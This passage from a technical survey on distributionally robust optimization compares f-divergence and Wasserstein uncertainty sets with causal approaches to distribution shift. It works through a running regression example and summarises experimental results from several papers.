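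The third theorem applies to finite data and restricted models with a single real-valued output. Any solution of the robust problem also solves an ordinary training problem with a steeper loss, one more sensitive to outliers. For a binary classifier, under a mild condition, the steeper loss is another valid surrogate for training-set accuracy. This result is weaker than the other two because a restricted model can give different classifiers under different surrogates. The robust classifier may differ from the ordinary one, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it to make fewer errors on shifted data.

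Training with an f-divergence ball rarely helped in experiments either. Hu and colleagues trained linear classifiers on eight datasets with a Kullback-Leibler ball of radius 0.5 and compared them with ordinary training in twelve cases across two kinds of shift. Ordinary training had a lower average test error in all twelve. When only the proportions of the classes, or of subcategories within them, could change, the ball gave a lower worst-case error than ordinary training in two of the twelve.

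Their remedy is to have the user sort the training data into categories and to require the adversary to weight all examples in a category equally. The adversary can then change the proportions of the categories but not the distribution within any of them. In causal terms, this is an intervention on the mechanism that determines the category. The method gave the lowest worst-case error in eleven of the twelve comparisons. On a letter-recognition dataset, it cut the worst-case error from 36.6% to 22.5%, although the average error rose from 14.3% to 19.3%. The test used the same categories as the training, so it shows only that the method works when the user has guessed the shift correctly.

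In *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control*, Holland (2024) found that the equivalence extends well beyond DRO. Under the zero-one loss, minimizing the error rate also minimizes quantiles of the loss, exponentially tilted averages and many other criteria for controlling bad outcomes. For binary classification, he also gives conditions under which minimizing a criterion that never decreases as losses grow also minimizes the error rate, even with a surrogate loss.

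Randomized classifiers are an exception, as Zhai and colleagues pointed out in work on CVaR. A deterministic classifier with 90% accuracy has a CVaR error of 1 at $\alpha=0.1$, because its mistakes make up the worst tenth of the data. Suppose each prediction instead comes from one of five classifiers picked at random, where the five average 90% accuracy and no two are wrong on the same point. The average accuracy is still 90%, but the mistakes are spread over more points and no point has an expected error above 0.2, so the CVaR error is 0.2.

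### Regression with normal data: least squares at every radius

The argument from two losses fails for the squared error, which takes a continuum of values, but with normal data the ball still does not recover anything like the causal predictor.

Let all the noises in the running example be normal. The error of a linear predictor $b$ is then normal with mean 0 and variance $R_0(b)$, its training risk, so we can write the squared error as $R_0(b)\,Z^2$ with $Z$ standard normal. The loss depends on the data only through $Z$. The adversary gains nothing by giving different weights to points with the same $Z$, since averaging those weights leaves the risk unchanged and, by convexity, cannot raise the divergence. Therefore

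$$\sup_{P:\,D_\varphi(P\|P_0)\le\rho}R_P(b)=c\,R_0(b),\qquad c=\sup\{\mathbb{E}_Q[Z^2]: D_\varphi(Q\,\|\,N(0,1))\le\rho\}.$$

The worst-case risk is $c$ times the training risk, and the constant $c$ depends on the divergence and the radius but not on $b$, so the same predictor minimizes both risks. This holds for jointly normal data with any number of features and for every f-divergence with finite $c$. For CVaR with $\alpha=0.1$, $c$ is about 4.39.

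Duchi and Namkoong had already observed, by a slightly different argument, that least squares is the robust solution for jointly normal data. They used the fact that its squared error is stochastically smaller than that of any other linear predictor. Fauß, Dytso and Poor (2020) proved in *MMSE Bounds Under Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constraints on the Joint Input-Output Distribution* that nonlinear predictors cannot do better either when the ball is defined by Kullback-Leibler divergence, and gave the exact constant.

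That constant is easy to find. The worst weights are proportional to $e^{\lambda Z^2}$ for some $\lambda>0$, which turns the standard normal into a normal with variance $c$. The Kullback-Leibler distance between the two is $(c-1-\ln c)/2$, so $c$ is the solution above 1 of

$$c-1-\ln c=2\rho.$$

To compare the ball with an intervention, let the laboratory's machine add normal noise of variance $m$ to $X_2$. The variance of $X_2$ given $Y$ rises from 1 to $1+m$ and no other mechanism changes, so the shifted distribution lies at distance

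$$\frac{m-\ln(1+m)}{2}$$

from the training distribution. The smallest ball that contains it has this radius, and substituting the radius into the equation for $c$ gives $c=1+m$. At $m=2$ the radius is 0.451 and $c$ is 3.

| Strength $m$ | Radius needed | $c$ | Least squares: risk under the intervention | Causal: risk under the intervention | Least squares: worst case in the ball | Causal: worst case in the ball |
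|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.153 | 2 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.451 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 1.195 | 5 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 5.00 |
| 10 | 3.801 | 11 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 5.50 | 11.00 |

At $m=2$, both predictors have a risk of 1 under the intervention, but over the ball the worst-case risk is 1.5 for least squares and 3 for the causal predictor. At $m=10$, the causal predictor has a third of the risk of least squares under the intervention, but its worst-case risk over the ball is still twice as high. The ratio of worst-case risks is 2 at every radius because the ratio of training risks is 2, so enlarging the ball does not change which predictor has the lower worst-case risk.

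This happens to the causal predictor because the ball also contains changes to the mechanism of $Y$. The causal predictor's error is $N_Y$. At radius 0.451, its worst distribution raises the variance of $N_Y$ from 1 to 3, which makes the disease itself less predictable, and leaves the exposure and the laboratory's machine unchanged. This change is exactly as large in Kullback-Leibler divergence as adding noise of variance 2 to the machine, so any radius that allows the added machine noise also allows the change to $N_Y$.

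For least squares, whose error is $(N_Y-N_2)/2$, the worst distribution raises the variances of both noises to 2 and gives them a correlation of −0.5. This changes the mechanism of $Y$ as well, and makes two independent noises dependent, as a hidden common cause would. Duchi and Namkoong remark that one can always read an f-divergence ball as a set of interventions on some unobserved variable that affects both the features and the target. They call this correspondence "essentially tautological" and do not specify the form of the interventions. In this example, they are mostly not the interventions the ball was meant to protect against. A ball on the conditional distribution of $X_2$ alone would exclude both of the worst cases just described.

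The distance also depends on details that don't affect the risk. A constant offset of $\sqrt2$ in every reading also has strength $m=2$, but it lies at distance 1 from the training distribution instead of 0.451, and a ball of radius 1 has $c\approx4.51$.

### The case for the ball: groups nobody has labeled

The best argument for f-divergence balls concerns a different problem, protecting groups in the data that nobody has labeled. A speech recognizer may work well on average and badly for speakers with a minority accent. If the speakers' accents aren't labeled, we can't compute the risk for each group, let alone minimize the largest one. But the distribution of any group that makes up a fraction $\alpha$ of the data is a reweighting of the data with no weight above $1/\alpha$. It therefore belongs to the CVaR ball for that $\alpha$, so the worst-case risk over the ball is an upper bound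 on the group's risk, even if we don't know who its members are.

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) proves a bound of this kind for the chi-square ball, with radius $(1/\alpha-1)^2$, which is 16 for a group that makes up a fifth of the data. A smaller radius is enough to cover a minority group. No weight $r$ exceeds $1/\alpha$, so $\mathbb{E}[r^2]\le1/\alpha$ and the chi-square divergence is at most $1/\alpha-1$, or 4 for the same group. Choosing the radius requires only a guess at the size of the smallest group worth protecting, which is much less information than a causal graph.

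The problem is also convenient to solve. If the loss is convex in the predictor's parameters, so is the worst-case risk. For CVaR and chi-square balls, *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) gives algorithms whose number of gradient evaluations does not grow with the size of the training set. In the paper's experiments, these algorithms were 9 to 36 times more efficient than methods that process the full dataset at each step.

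Hashimoto and colleagues studied what happens when badly served users leave, so that the next model trains on even fewer of them. They built autocomplete systems from 366,361 tweets in two dialects, African-American English and Standard American English, and had 1,000 online workers try them. They used the answers to simulate how the user population would change. With the chi-square ball, median satisfaction in the minority group was 4.0 out of 5 instead of 3.7, and the share of users willing to continue was 0.85 instead of 0.7. The majority lost a little on both measures. Hu and colleagues' result does not apply here, because a language model trains on the probabilities it assigns to words, and the study measured the satisfaction of particular users instead of an error rate.

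An experiment by Duchi and Namkoong shows the benefit and the limit of reweighting. They trained classifiers on handwritten digits, with between 0% and 10% of the images replaced by typed digits, and tested them on held-out digits of both kinds. The table gives the errors on typed digits.

| Typed digits in training | Error, ordinary training | Error, chi-square ball |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.35% | 16.78% |
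| 0.1% | 12.14% | 10.40% |
| 1% | 6.01% | 5.18% |
| 10% | 2.10% | 0.61% |

When typed digits made up a tenth of the training data, optimizing over the ball removed about 70% of the errors on them, while the error on handwritten digits rose by at most 0.2 percentage points. When the training data had no typed digits to reweight, it made little difference overall, and the error on the digit 6 rose from 35.63% to 38.39%. The gains are compatible with the theorems for classification, which concern either the worst case over the whole ball or unrestricted functions. The experiment used a linear classifier on fixed features, and a steeper loss can make such a model fit a minority that it would otherwise fit poorly.

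The ball's solution can also differ from least squares in regression when the data contain hidden groups. The derivation above required the errors of all linear predictors to have the same shape and differ only in scale, which is no longer true for a mixture. Suppose a tenth of the training records come from a laboratory whose machine adds normal noise of variance 10, and nobody noted which records these are. The average shift strength is 1, so least squares on the pooled data gives (0.67, 0.33). Duchi and Namkoong prove for mixtures of this kind that, as $\alpha$ shrinks to zero, the CVaR solution approaches the predictor with the smallest risk on the worst group. Here that is (0.92, 0.08), the best predictor for a bounded intervention with $m=10$, and finding it requires no group labels.

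The procedure found it because the data already contained the intervention, and it would have responded to any other difference in the same way. If the extra noise of variance 10 is in the disease instead of the machine, the same procedure moves from (0.33, 0.67) to (0.08, 0.92), toward the predictor that relies almost entirely on the laboratory reading. That is the correct response if patients with this extra variation in disease will become more common, but it is close to the worst possible response if the next hospital has a different machine.

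Large balls also have drawbacks. A few corrupted records with huge losses look the same as a neglected minority, and Hashimoto and colleagues leave open whether a method can both protect unknown groups and reject outliers. They also describe fairness as fundamentally a causal question and consider their method unsuitable for decisions about loans or admissions. Larger balls can also require more data. Duchi and Namkoong study divergences for which $\varphi$ grows like $t^k$, where a smaller $k$ gives a larger ball. Below $k=2$, the excess worst-case risk shrinks more slowly than the usual $n^{-1/2}$ in the sample size $n$ (at $k=1.5$, like $n^{-1/3}$), and they show that no estimator can achieve a better rate in general.

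### Models that fit every training point

All of this assumes that reweighting affects the fitted model. A large neural network can often fit its training data perfectly. Every training loss is then zero, so every weighted average of the losses is zero, and so is the worst-case risk over a ball around the training sample. Many models achieve this, and the training procedure determines which one is fitted.

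*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) explains why training on weighted losses does not improve over ordinary training (empirical risk minimization, or ERM), even if the weights change along the way. The result covers most versions of DRO, including group DRO, which reweights labeled groups, so it applies even when group labels are available.

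The argument is simplest for a linear model trained with squared loss that has more parameters than training points. Each gradient step adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters. Weighting the training points differently changes the combination, but the parameters can still only move within the space that the inputs span. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one reachable point fits all the data, so ordinary training and any weighting that drives the training error to zero end there if they start from the same parameters. In a small demonstration with five images of the digit 0 and one of the digit 1, ordinary training, fixed weights and group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

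For very wide networks with squared loss, the difference between the reweighted and ordinary models' predictions vanishes as the width grows. For linear classifiers with logistic loss, all the methods reach the largest-margin boundary. Penalizing large parameters helps only if the penalty is strong enough to make the training fit noticeably worse. In the wide-network regression case, if the training error still falls below $\epsilon$, the predictions stay within about $\sqrt\epsilon$ of the ordinary model's.

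The theorems assume long training and networks so wide that they behave almost like linear models, and later work has mostly explored what happens outside those conditions. *Contextures* (2025) restates the result, again requiring more parameters than samples. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, agree that weights make no difference at the end of training but find that they make a clear difference near the beginning. They trained a small network on four classes of digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10. Ordinary training learned to tell the two rare classes apart only around step 183, while the reweighted version had improved on all the classes by step 70. Stopping early can preserve a benefit that further training would erase. Zhai and colleagues had anticipated this, but they cite benchmark studies in which robust methods did not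 significantly outperform ordinary training in real applications, even with early stopping.

*Reweighting Improves Conditional Risk Bounds* (2025) studies statistical error instead of the endpoint of training, and shows that well-chosen weights can tighten the error bound in selected regions of the data. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies models with fewer parameters than data points, as when one refits only the last layer of a trained network. Weights still affect the solution in such models. Duchi and Namkoong trained digit classifiers of this type, refitting a linear layer on 4,509 fixed features with 60,000 training images and limiting the size of its coefficients.

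## Choosing which features a Wasserstein ball may move

A Wasserstein ball can include combinations of features that never occur in training, because its adversary moves data points instead of reweighting them. Unlike an f-divergence ball, it also has a transport cost, which can penalize moving some features more than others. In the running example, the choice of transport cost largely determines which predictor is best. If moving the cause and moving the laboratory reading are penalized equally, and the ball is large enough, the best predictor uses neither. If only the reading can move, the best predictor is the causal one.

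### The distance and its dual form

A transport plan $\pi$ assigns each training point $z=(x,y)$ a destination $z'=(x',y')$, possibly at random. Let $c(z,z')$ be the price of the move, with $c(z,z)=0$. The transport discrepancy between the training distribution $P_0$ and another distribution $P$ is the average price of the cheapest plan that turns one into the other:

$$D_c(P,P_0)=\inf_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[c(z,z')].$$

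If $c$ is the squared distance between the points, the square root of $D_c$ is the Wasserstein distance of order two. The ball of radius $r$ contains every $P$ with $D_c(P,P_0)\le r^2$, so with squared distances $r$ is the largest root-mean-square distance the points may move. *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning* (Blanchet, Kang and Murthy, 2016) also allows $c$ to be infinite, which rules out some moves altogether.

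Searching over all these distributions looks hopeless, but the problem has a dual form with a single unknown number:

$$\sup_{D_c(P,P_0)\le r^2}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]=\min_{\gamma\ge0}\Big\{\gamma r^2+\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\big[\sup_{z'}\{\ell(z')-\gamma\,c(z,z')\}\big]\Big\}.$$

The adversary now moves each training point separately, to wherever the loss minus $\gamma$ times the transport cost is largest. The number $\gamma$ converts transport cost into units of loss, and the minimization sets it so that the total transport cost stays within the allowed limit.

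For linear regression we can solve this by hand. Hold $Y$ fixed by making any change to it infinitely expensive, and let moving the features by $\Delta$ cost $\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$. A point with error $e$ then has error $e-b^\top\Delta$. The most damaging direction is along $b$, where a move of length $s$ raises the size of the error to $|e|+s\lVert b\rVert$. Maximizing $(|e|+s\lVert b\rVert)^2-\gamma s^2$ over $s$ gives $e^2\gamma/(\gamma-\lVert b\rVert^2)$, as long as $\gamma>\lVert b\rVert^2$. Averaging over the points and minimizing over $\gamma$ leaves

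$$\text{worst-case risk}=\big(\sqrt{R_0(b)}+r\lVert b\rVert\big)^2.$$

At the optimum, each point moves a distance $r|e|/\sqrt{R_0(b)}$, so the points the predictor already gets most wrong move furthest.

Blanchet and colleagues prove the formula for a family of norms. If the ball measures distance between feature vectors in the $\ell_q$ norm, the penalty uses the $\ell_p$ norm with $1/p+1/q=1$. With $q=\infty$, the penalty is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and the robust predictor is the square-root lasso, a standard method for selecting variables. They derive similar identities for regularized logistic regression and support vector machines. They aimed to explain regularization as protection against sampling error and designed their rule for the radius accordingly, which leaves open whether the same ball protects against a change of hospital.

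### Equal prices

In the running example, $X_1$ has a covariance of 1 with $Y$ and $X_2$ has a covariance of 2. Suppose both features are equally easy to move. The penalty $r\lVert b\rVert$ then pulls both coefficients toward zero. At $b=0$, moving away from zero lowers $\sqrt{R_0(b)}$ at a rate of at most $\sqrt{1^2+2^2}/\sqrt2\approx1.58$ per unit of $\lVert b\rVert$. Once $r$ reaches that value, the penalty on any nonzero predictor is at least as large as the reduction in $\sqrt{R_0(b)}$, so the best worst-case predictor always guesses zero.

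The table compares this ball with one in which only $X_2$ can move. It also gives each predictor's risk under an actual shift of strength $m=4$ in the laboratory machine.

| Radius $r$ | Equal prices: best predictor | Its risk at $m=4$ | Only $X_2$ can move: best predictor | Its risk at $m=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.50, 0.50) | 1.50 | (0.50, 0.50) | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | (0.33, 0.46) | 1.39 | (0.69, 0.31) | 0.96 |
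| 1 | (0.21, 0.35) | 1.23 | (1, 0) | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | (0.05, 0.09) | 1.60 | (1, 0) | 1.00 |
| 1.58 or more | (0, 0) | 2.00 | (1, 0) | 1.00 |

When the ball lets both features move equally, the predictor shifts its relative weight toward the unstable feature as the ball grows. Least squares weights the two features equally, but just before the collapse $X_2$ has almost twice the weight of $X_1$. The penalty treats the coefficients alike, so the feature with the larger covariance, here the laboratory reading, keeps more of its weight. Some shrinkage helps at $m=4$ because it reduces the weight on $X_2$ as well as $X_1$, but no radius brings the risk below about 1.22, compared with 1 for the causal predictor.

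The square-root lasso does worse. It drops $X_1$ at $r\approx0.58$ and uses only the laboratory reading until it drops that too, at $r\approx1.41$. Between these radii, someone who took the selected variable to be the robust one would choose the laboratory reading, when the robust variable is $X_1$.

"Equal" also depends on units. If we rescale both features to have a standard deviation of 1, the collapse happens at $r\approx1.08$, and just before it the rescaled reading has about 1.15 times the weight of exposure. That is milder, but standardizing is also a choice about how far each feature may move relative to the other, and it uses no information about which feature is stable.

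### A cause that moves without its effect

Like ridge regression, a ball that weights changes in all features equally treats a change in exposure as a measurement error that leaves the disease unchanged. If the adversary changes a patient's exposure from 0 to 2 and leaves the severity at 0, the causal predictor is wrong by 2, although a real rise in exposure would have raised the severity too. The causal predictor's worst-case risk over the ball is $(1+r)^2$, which exceeds the risk of always guessing zero when $r$ is above 0.41.

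*Stable Adversarial Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) describes the same difficulty. When the adversary perturbs a stable feature, the target should change too, but its correct new value is unknown. One of the paper's examples is telling waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. Changing only the background gives a plausible new photograph that is still correctly labeled, but changing the bird without updating the label gives a mislabeled one. Training against enough mislabeled photographs teaches the classifier to ignore the bird when predicting the label.

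The simplest remedy is to make such moves expensive. Let moving feature $k$ by $\Delta_k$ cost $w_k^2\Delta_k^2$. Rescaling the features turns this into the case already solved, and the worst-case risk becomes

$$\Big(\sqrt{R_0(b)}+r\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k b_k^2/w_k^2}\Big)^2.$$

An infinite price on $X_1$ removes $b_1$ from the penalty. With $w_2=1$, what remains is $(\sqrt{R_0(b)}+r|b_2|)^2$. As before, $b_1=1-b_2$ is the best choice whatever $b_2$ is, so the task is to minimize

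$$\sqrt{(1-b_2)^2+b_2^2}+r|b_2|.$$

As $b_2$ increases from 0, the first term initially falls at rate 1 and the second rises at rate $r$. The minimum is therefore at $b_2=0$ for every $r\ge1$, which gives the causal predictor $(1,0)$.

The threshold is 1 because the adversary can subtract $N_Y$ from every reading, which turns $X_2=X_1+N_Y+N_2$ into $X_1+N_2$. The mean squared distance moved is $\mathbb{E}[N_Y^2]=1$, so the ball of radius 1 just contains this distribution. Under this distribution, the reading carries no information about $Y$ beyond what exposure provides, so no predictor of any kind has a risk below 1. The causal predictor's risk is 1 everywhere in the ball, so no predictor has a lower worst-case risk.

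This is exact only if the transport cost on $X_1$ is infinite. A large finite cost on a causal feature slows the shrinkage of its coefficient but doesn't stop it. With $w_1=10$, the best predictor is about (0.81, 0.14) at $r=1$ and still collapses to zero, but at a larger radius, $r\approx7.2$.

### What the adversary may know when it moves a point

The ball in which only $X_2$ can move looks as if it should match the set of shifts in the laboratory machine, but it is larger. Expanding its worst-case risk gives

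$$R_0(b)+r^2b_2^2+2r|b_2|\sqrt{R_0(b)}.$$

The first two terms are the worst-case risk under independent shifts of strength up to $M=r^2$. The third arises because the adversary can also make the shift depend on the prediction error, lowering the reading for patients whose severity the predictor already underestimates. For the predictor (0.75, 0.25), which is optimal for independent shifts up to $M=2$, the extra term raises the worst-case risk from 0.75 to 1.31.

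Every distribution in this ball still comes from an intervention on $X_2$, since exposure and severity keep their joint distribution and only the equation for the reading changes. But the new equation may depend on any other variable in the model. Allowing this is sensible if someone could alter the readings after looking at the patients' files, but it makes the ball too cautious for a miscalibrated machine, whose errors don't depend on what the files contain.

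One can restrict the transport plan instead of changing the transport cost. *Optimal transport and Wasserstein distances for causal models* (Cheridito and Eckstein, 2023) lets the new value of a variable depend only on its own old value, the old and new values of its direct causes in a given graph, and fresh independent noise. The same must hold for the reverse plan, which turns the new distribution back into the old one. If every variable is connected to every other in both directions, the restriction has no effect and the distance is the ordinary Wasserstein distance. Missing arrows restrict the plan, so distances grow and a ball of a given radius contains fewer distributions.

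They show that, under suitable assumptions, the average effect of a treatment changes continuously when changes in the distribution are measured this way, whereas an arbitrarily small change in the ordinary distance can make the effect jump. *Robust Optimization in Causal Models and G-Causal Normalizing Flows* (Visentin and Cheridito, 2025) gives a small example. Let $X$ be $\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ with equal probability and let $Y$ be the sign of $X$. However small $\varepsilon$ is, $X$ predicts $Y$ perfectly. Moving every $X$ to 0 and leaving $Y$ alone shifts the distribution by only $\varepsilon$ in the ordinary Wasserstein distance, but $X$ no longer predicts $Y$ and the best squared error jumps from 0 to 1. The restricted distance remains at least 1, because a plan that respects the graph has to redraw $Y$ when its cause no longer determines it. An ordinary ball of tiny radius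 can therefore contain a distribution in which a true cause no longer has any relation to the target.

Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport*, also hold the structural equations fixed. Only the noise distributions can change, and the transport plan must move each noise independently of the others. They prove that, for distributions compatible with the equations and at a given radius, the structural ball lies inside the graph-based ball, which lies inside a ball that respects only the causal order, which lies inside the ordinary ball.

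The running example shows the effect of each restriction when we keep $X_1$ and $Y$ immovable and vary only what the shift in $X_2$ can depend on.

| Ball in which only $X_2$ moves | The shift can depend on | Best linear predictor at $r=1$ | Its worst-case risk | Causal predictor optimal from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, or respecting the order $X_1,Y,X_2$ | $X_1$, $Y$ and $X_2$ | (1, 0) | 1.00 | $r=1$ |
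| Respecting the graph | $Y$ and $X_2$ | (0.94, 0.18) | 0.94 | $r\approx1.41$ |
| Respecting the equations | $N_2$ | (0.80, 0.20) | 0.80 | No finite $r$ |

Respecting the order makes no difference because every other variable comes before $X_2$. Respecting the graph prevents the adversary from subtracting $N_Y = Y-X_1$ from $X_2$, because the exposure $X_1$ is not a direct cause of the reading $X_2$. The adversary can still subtract $Y$, which amounts to replacing the machine with one that no longer responds to the disease. The mean squared shift is then $\mathbb{E}[Y^2]=2$, which explains the threshold of $\sqrt2$.

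Respecting the equations rules that out too. All the adversary can do is enlarge the noise $N_2$, whose root mean square can rise from 1 to at most $1+r$. The worst-case risk is then

$$(1-b_1-b_2)^2+(1-b_2)^2+(1+r)^2b_2^2,$$

which is exactly the worst-case risk under independent shifts with $M=r^2+2r$. A Wasserstein ball can therefore reproduce the bounded intervention set, provided that only the right noise can move and its movement can't depend on the others. The definition by Ehyaei and colleagues lets every noise change. Someone who includes the target among the variables has to forbid changes to the target's own noise, or the ball will contain changes to the mechanism of $Y$.

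The structural ball is the smallest, but its size alone is not a reason to prefer it. Ehyaei and colleagues criticize the graph-based ball for ignoring the strength of relationships, so that a very weak effect in the training data can become a strong one in the ball. Whether that is unrealistic depends on the application. If the next hospital may use a test that responds less to severity, the coefficient in the equation for $X_2$ can change, and a ball that fixes this coefficient protects against too little.

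Their comparison uses two variables, age and education, with education equal to $\alpha$ times age plus noise. No direct method for computing the graph-based distance was available, so they sampled 10,000 distributions from each of the two smaller balls and compared the largest average losses. For the squared difference of the two variables, the graph-based ball's worst case was 5.5% higher than the structural ball's at radius 0.1 and 29.6% higher at radius 0.4. For the absolute value of the sum, the gap was about 1% or less. The structural version has no duality theorem yet, so there is no general method for training a predictor against it, although they give an algorithm for a relaxed version of the distance.

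### "Causal" transport usually means time order

In mathematical finance, a causal transport plan is one that moves a process without using information from the future. Much of the literature on "causal optimal transport" uses the word in this sense, which has nothing to do with interventions. *Duality of causal distributionally robust optimization* (Jiang, 2024) is an example. When the decision is whether to sell a share today, an ordinary Wasserstein ball lets the adversary adjust today's price slightly according to tomorrow's, so anyone who notices the pattern can infer tomorrow's price from today's. Ruling out such plans makes the ball smaller and more realistic for decisions over time. The restriction doesn't change the worst case if both the loss and the transport cost are sums of separate terms for each time step.

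In the framework of Cheridito and Eckstein, this is the special case of a graph in which each variable is a direct cause of all the later ones. The graph encodes the order of the variables but not which earlier ones matter. *Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization with Causal and Continuous Structure* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) uses a related definition, in which the new features must be independent of the old outcome given the old features. This condition restricts what the adversary can use, but it treats both exposure and the laboratory reading as features, so it cannot favor the cause over the effect.

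Visentin and Cheridito note this clash of terms and avoid it by calling their distances "G-causal", after the graph $G$. They also prove a result about interventions, extending the theorem of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues on direct causes from squared error to any loss function. They note that both versions require the causes to stay within the range of values seen in training. It helps to check whether "causal DRO" refers to variables ordered by time or connected by mechanisms, because a guarantee based on time order does not protect against an unstable feature.

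### Prices derived from structural equations

Someone who knows the structural equations can use them to define the transport cost, without restricting the transport plan. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025) do this for fairness in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models*. They want a predictor to treat a person the same as that person's counterfactual twin, who has the same noise values but a different value of a protected attribute such as gender.

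In their example, education is gender plus noise, and income is gender plus twice education plus noise. A man with education 1 and income 1 has a female twin with education 0 and income −2. Adding up the differences in education and income puts them 4 units apart, although they differ only in gender and its consequences. The derived cost instead measures the distance between the noise terms recovered from each person's education and income, which is zero for twins. Moving a person to a twin therefore has zero cost. No move changes the label.

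For a linear structural causal model the worst case again has a closed form. If the protected attribute has a limited range, the training risk in the formula becomes the average, over people, of the largest loss among a person's twins. The penalty applies to the total effect of each noise on the prediction. Extra talent for education also raises income, so its coefficient in the penalty is the coefficient of education plus twice that of income. If the attribute has an unlimited range, the worst-case risk is finite only when its total effect on the prediction is zero. With the equations above this would require

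$$b_{\text{gender}}+b_{\text{education}}+3b_{\text{income}}=0.$$

The predictor may use the attribute to cancel out what can be inferred about it from education and income. In experiments on records of income and criminal recidivism, the method reduced the number of people whose prediction differed from that of a similar person or twin, but it was slightly less accurate than ordinary training.

In the running example, the best predictor depends on which feature moves freely. Suppose that feature can move any distance without using any of the radius, and $r=0$ for everything else. If the free feature is $X_2$, its total effect on the prediction must be zero, so $b_2=0$ and the best predictor is the causal one. If it is $X_1$, then $X_2$ moves along with it and the condition is $b_1+b_2=0$. The best predictor is then $(-1/2,1/2)$, which subtracts exposure from the reading and predicts only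 from the difference. Its training risk is 1.5, three times that of least squares.

In the second case, a cause moves and the label stays fixed. This is deliberate for gender, because the user has decided that its influence on the label should not count, but for exposure it is an error about how disease arises. The mathematics is the same for both, so the choice of a free attribute has to depend on the predictor's purpose. The label also stays fixed when the other features move at a finite transport cost, so any causes of the label among them are shrunk as before.

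### Prices learned from data

Structural equations are seldom known, so one alternative is to learn the penalties for moving each feature. The meaning of these penalties depends entirely on the criterion used to choose them. Wu, Ning and Shi (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Control with End-to-End Statistically Guaranteed Metric Learning*, replace the distance $\lVert z'-z\rVert$ with $\lVert\Lambda(z'-z)\rVert$ and learn the matrix $\Lambda$. They control a linear system subject to random disturbances, and tune $\Lambda$ to improve the system's performance from a range of starting states. They adjust the radius along with $\Lambda$ so that the ball still contains the true distribution with high probability. The resulting ball is less conservative in directions that matter for control. The criterion doesn't distinguish stable relations from unstable ones, so there is no reason to expect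 it to produce a causal predictor.

Stable Adversarial Learning, the method of Liu and colleagues, chooses prices for stability and needs data from several environments. It gives each feature a price $w_k\ge1$, with the smallest price equal to 1, and forbids changes to $Y$. Training then alternates between two steps. With the prices fixed, the method moves the training inputs by gradient ascent to raise the loss minus the transport cost, and fits the predictor to the moved inputs. It then adjusts the prices to reduce

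$$\text{average loss over the training environments}+\alpha\times\text{largest difference in loss between two of them}.$$

Prices can only rise above 1, so the learned ball lies inside the equal-price ball of the same radius.

In the first test of Stable Adversarial Learning, the target was $Y=5S+S^2$ plus noise, and a second feature was $V=aY$ plus noise. The training set had 180 points with $a=1$ and 20 with $a=-0.1$, and the test values of $a$ ranged from −2 to 2. Training with a ball that penalizes movement in both features equally shrank both coefficients as the radius grew, and the resulting model predicted poorly, much as in the running example. Stable Adversarial Learning reduced the coefficient of $V$ but barely changed the coefficient of $S$.

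A larger simulation also generated the unstable features from the target. It had three training environments and seven test environments in which these features' link to the target grew weaker. The table gives the prediction errors in the first training environment and the last test environment.

| Method | Five stable, five unstable: training | Five stable, five unstable: test | Nine stable, one unstable: training | Nine stable, one unstable: test |
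|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.281 | 0.824 | 0.272 | 0.580 |
| Equal-price Wasserstein ball | 0.282 | 1.165 | 0.300 | 0.596 |
| Invariant risk minimization | 0.287 | 0.504 | 0.306 | 0.394 |
| Stable Adversarial Learning | 0.324 | 0.458 | 0.290 | 0.294 |

The ball that penalized changes to every feature equally did worse than ordinary training, which fits the calculation above, where such a ball moved relative weight toward the unstable feature. However, when the researchers created the instability by selecting data points in a biased way, its average error in the strongest case was 0.532, lower than the 0.572 for ordinary training but higher than the 0.477 for invariant risk minimization and the 0.452 for the ball with learned penalties.

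On real data the pattern was similar but the gains were smaller. Models trained on houses built between 1900 and 1919 were used to predict the prices of newer ones. Learning how heavily to weight changes in each feature gave the lowest average error, but slightly higher error on the oldest houses. On images of digits whose color was misleading at test time, the method was 57% accurate, compared with 51% for invariant risk minimization, 48% for the ball that weights all features equally and 8.5% for ordinary training. Guessing would give 50%, and random errors in the labels limit a classifier that reads the digits to about 80%, so the method achieved only a small part of the possible improvement over guessing.

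The theory behind the method assumes that the unstable features add nothing to the prediction of $Y$ once the stable ones are known. Both simulations that generate an unstable feature from $Y$ violate this assumption, as does the running example, where the reading carries information about $N_Y$ that exposure lacks. The method worked in the simulations anyway, and the criterion for the prices explains why. Suppose there are two training environments, one with no shift in the laboratory machine and one with a shift of strength $m_1$. The losses of a predictor $b$ in the two environments are $R_0(b)$ and $R_0(b)+m_1b_2^2$, so the criterion equals

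$$R_0(b)+\big(\tfrac12+\alpha\big)m_1b_2^2.$$

This is the worst-case risk for bounded shifts of $X_2$ with $M=(\tfrac12+\alpha)m_1$. The difference between the environments identifies the direction of the shift, and $\alpha$ sets its size. If $X_1$ cannot move and the radius is suitable, the Wasserstein ball yields the predictor that minimizes this criterion, but one could also minimize the criterion over $b$ directly. If the same machine served both environments, $m_1$ would be zero, the criterion would reduce to the training risk, and the learned transport costs would not protect against a new machine.

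## Building the set from training environments: mixing or extrapolating

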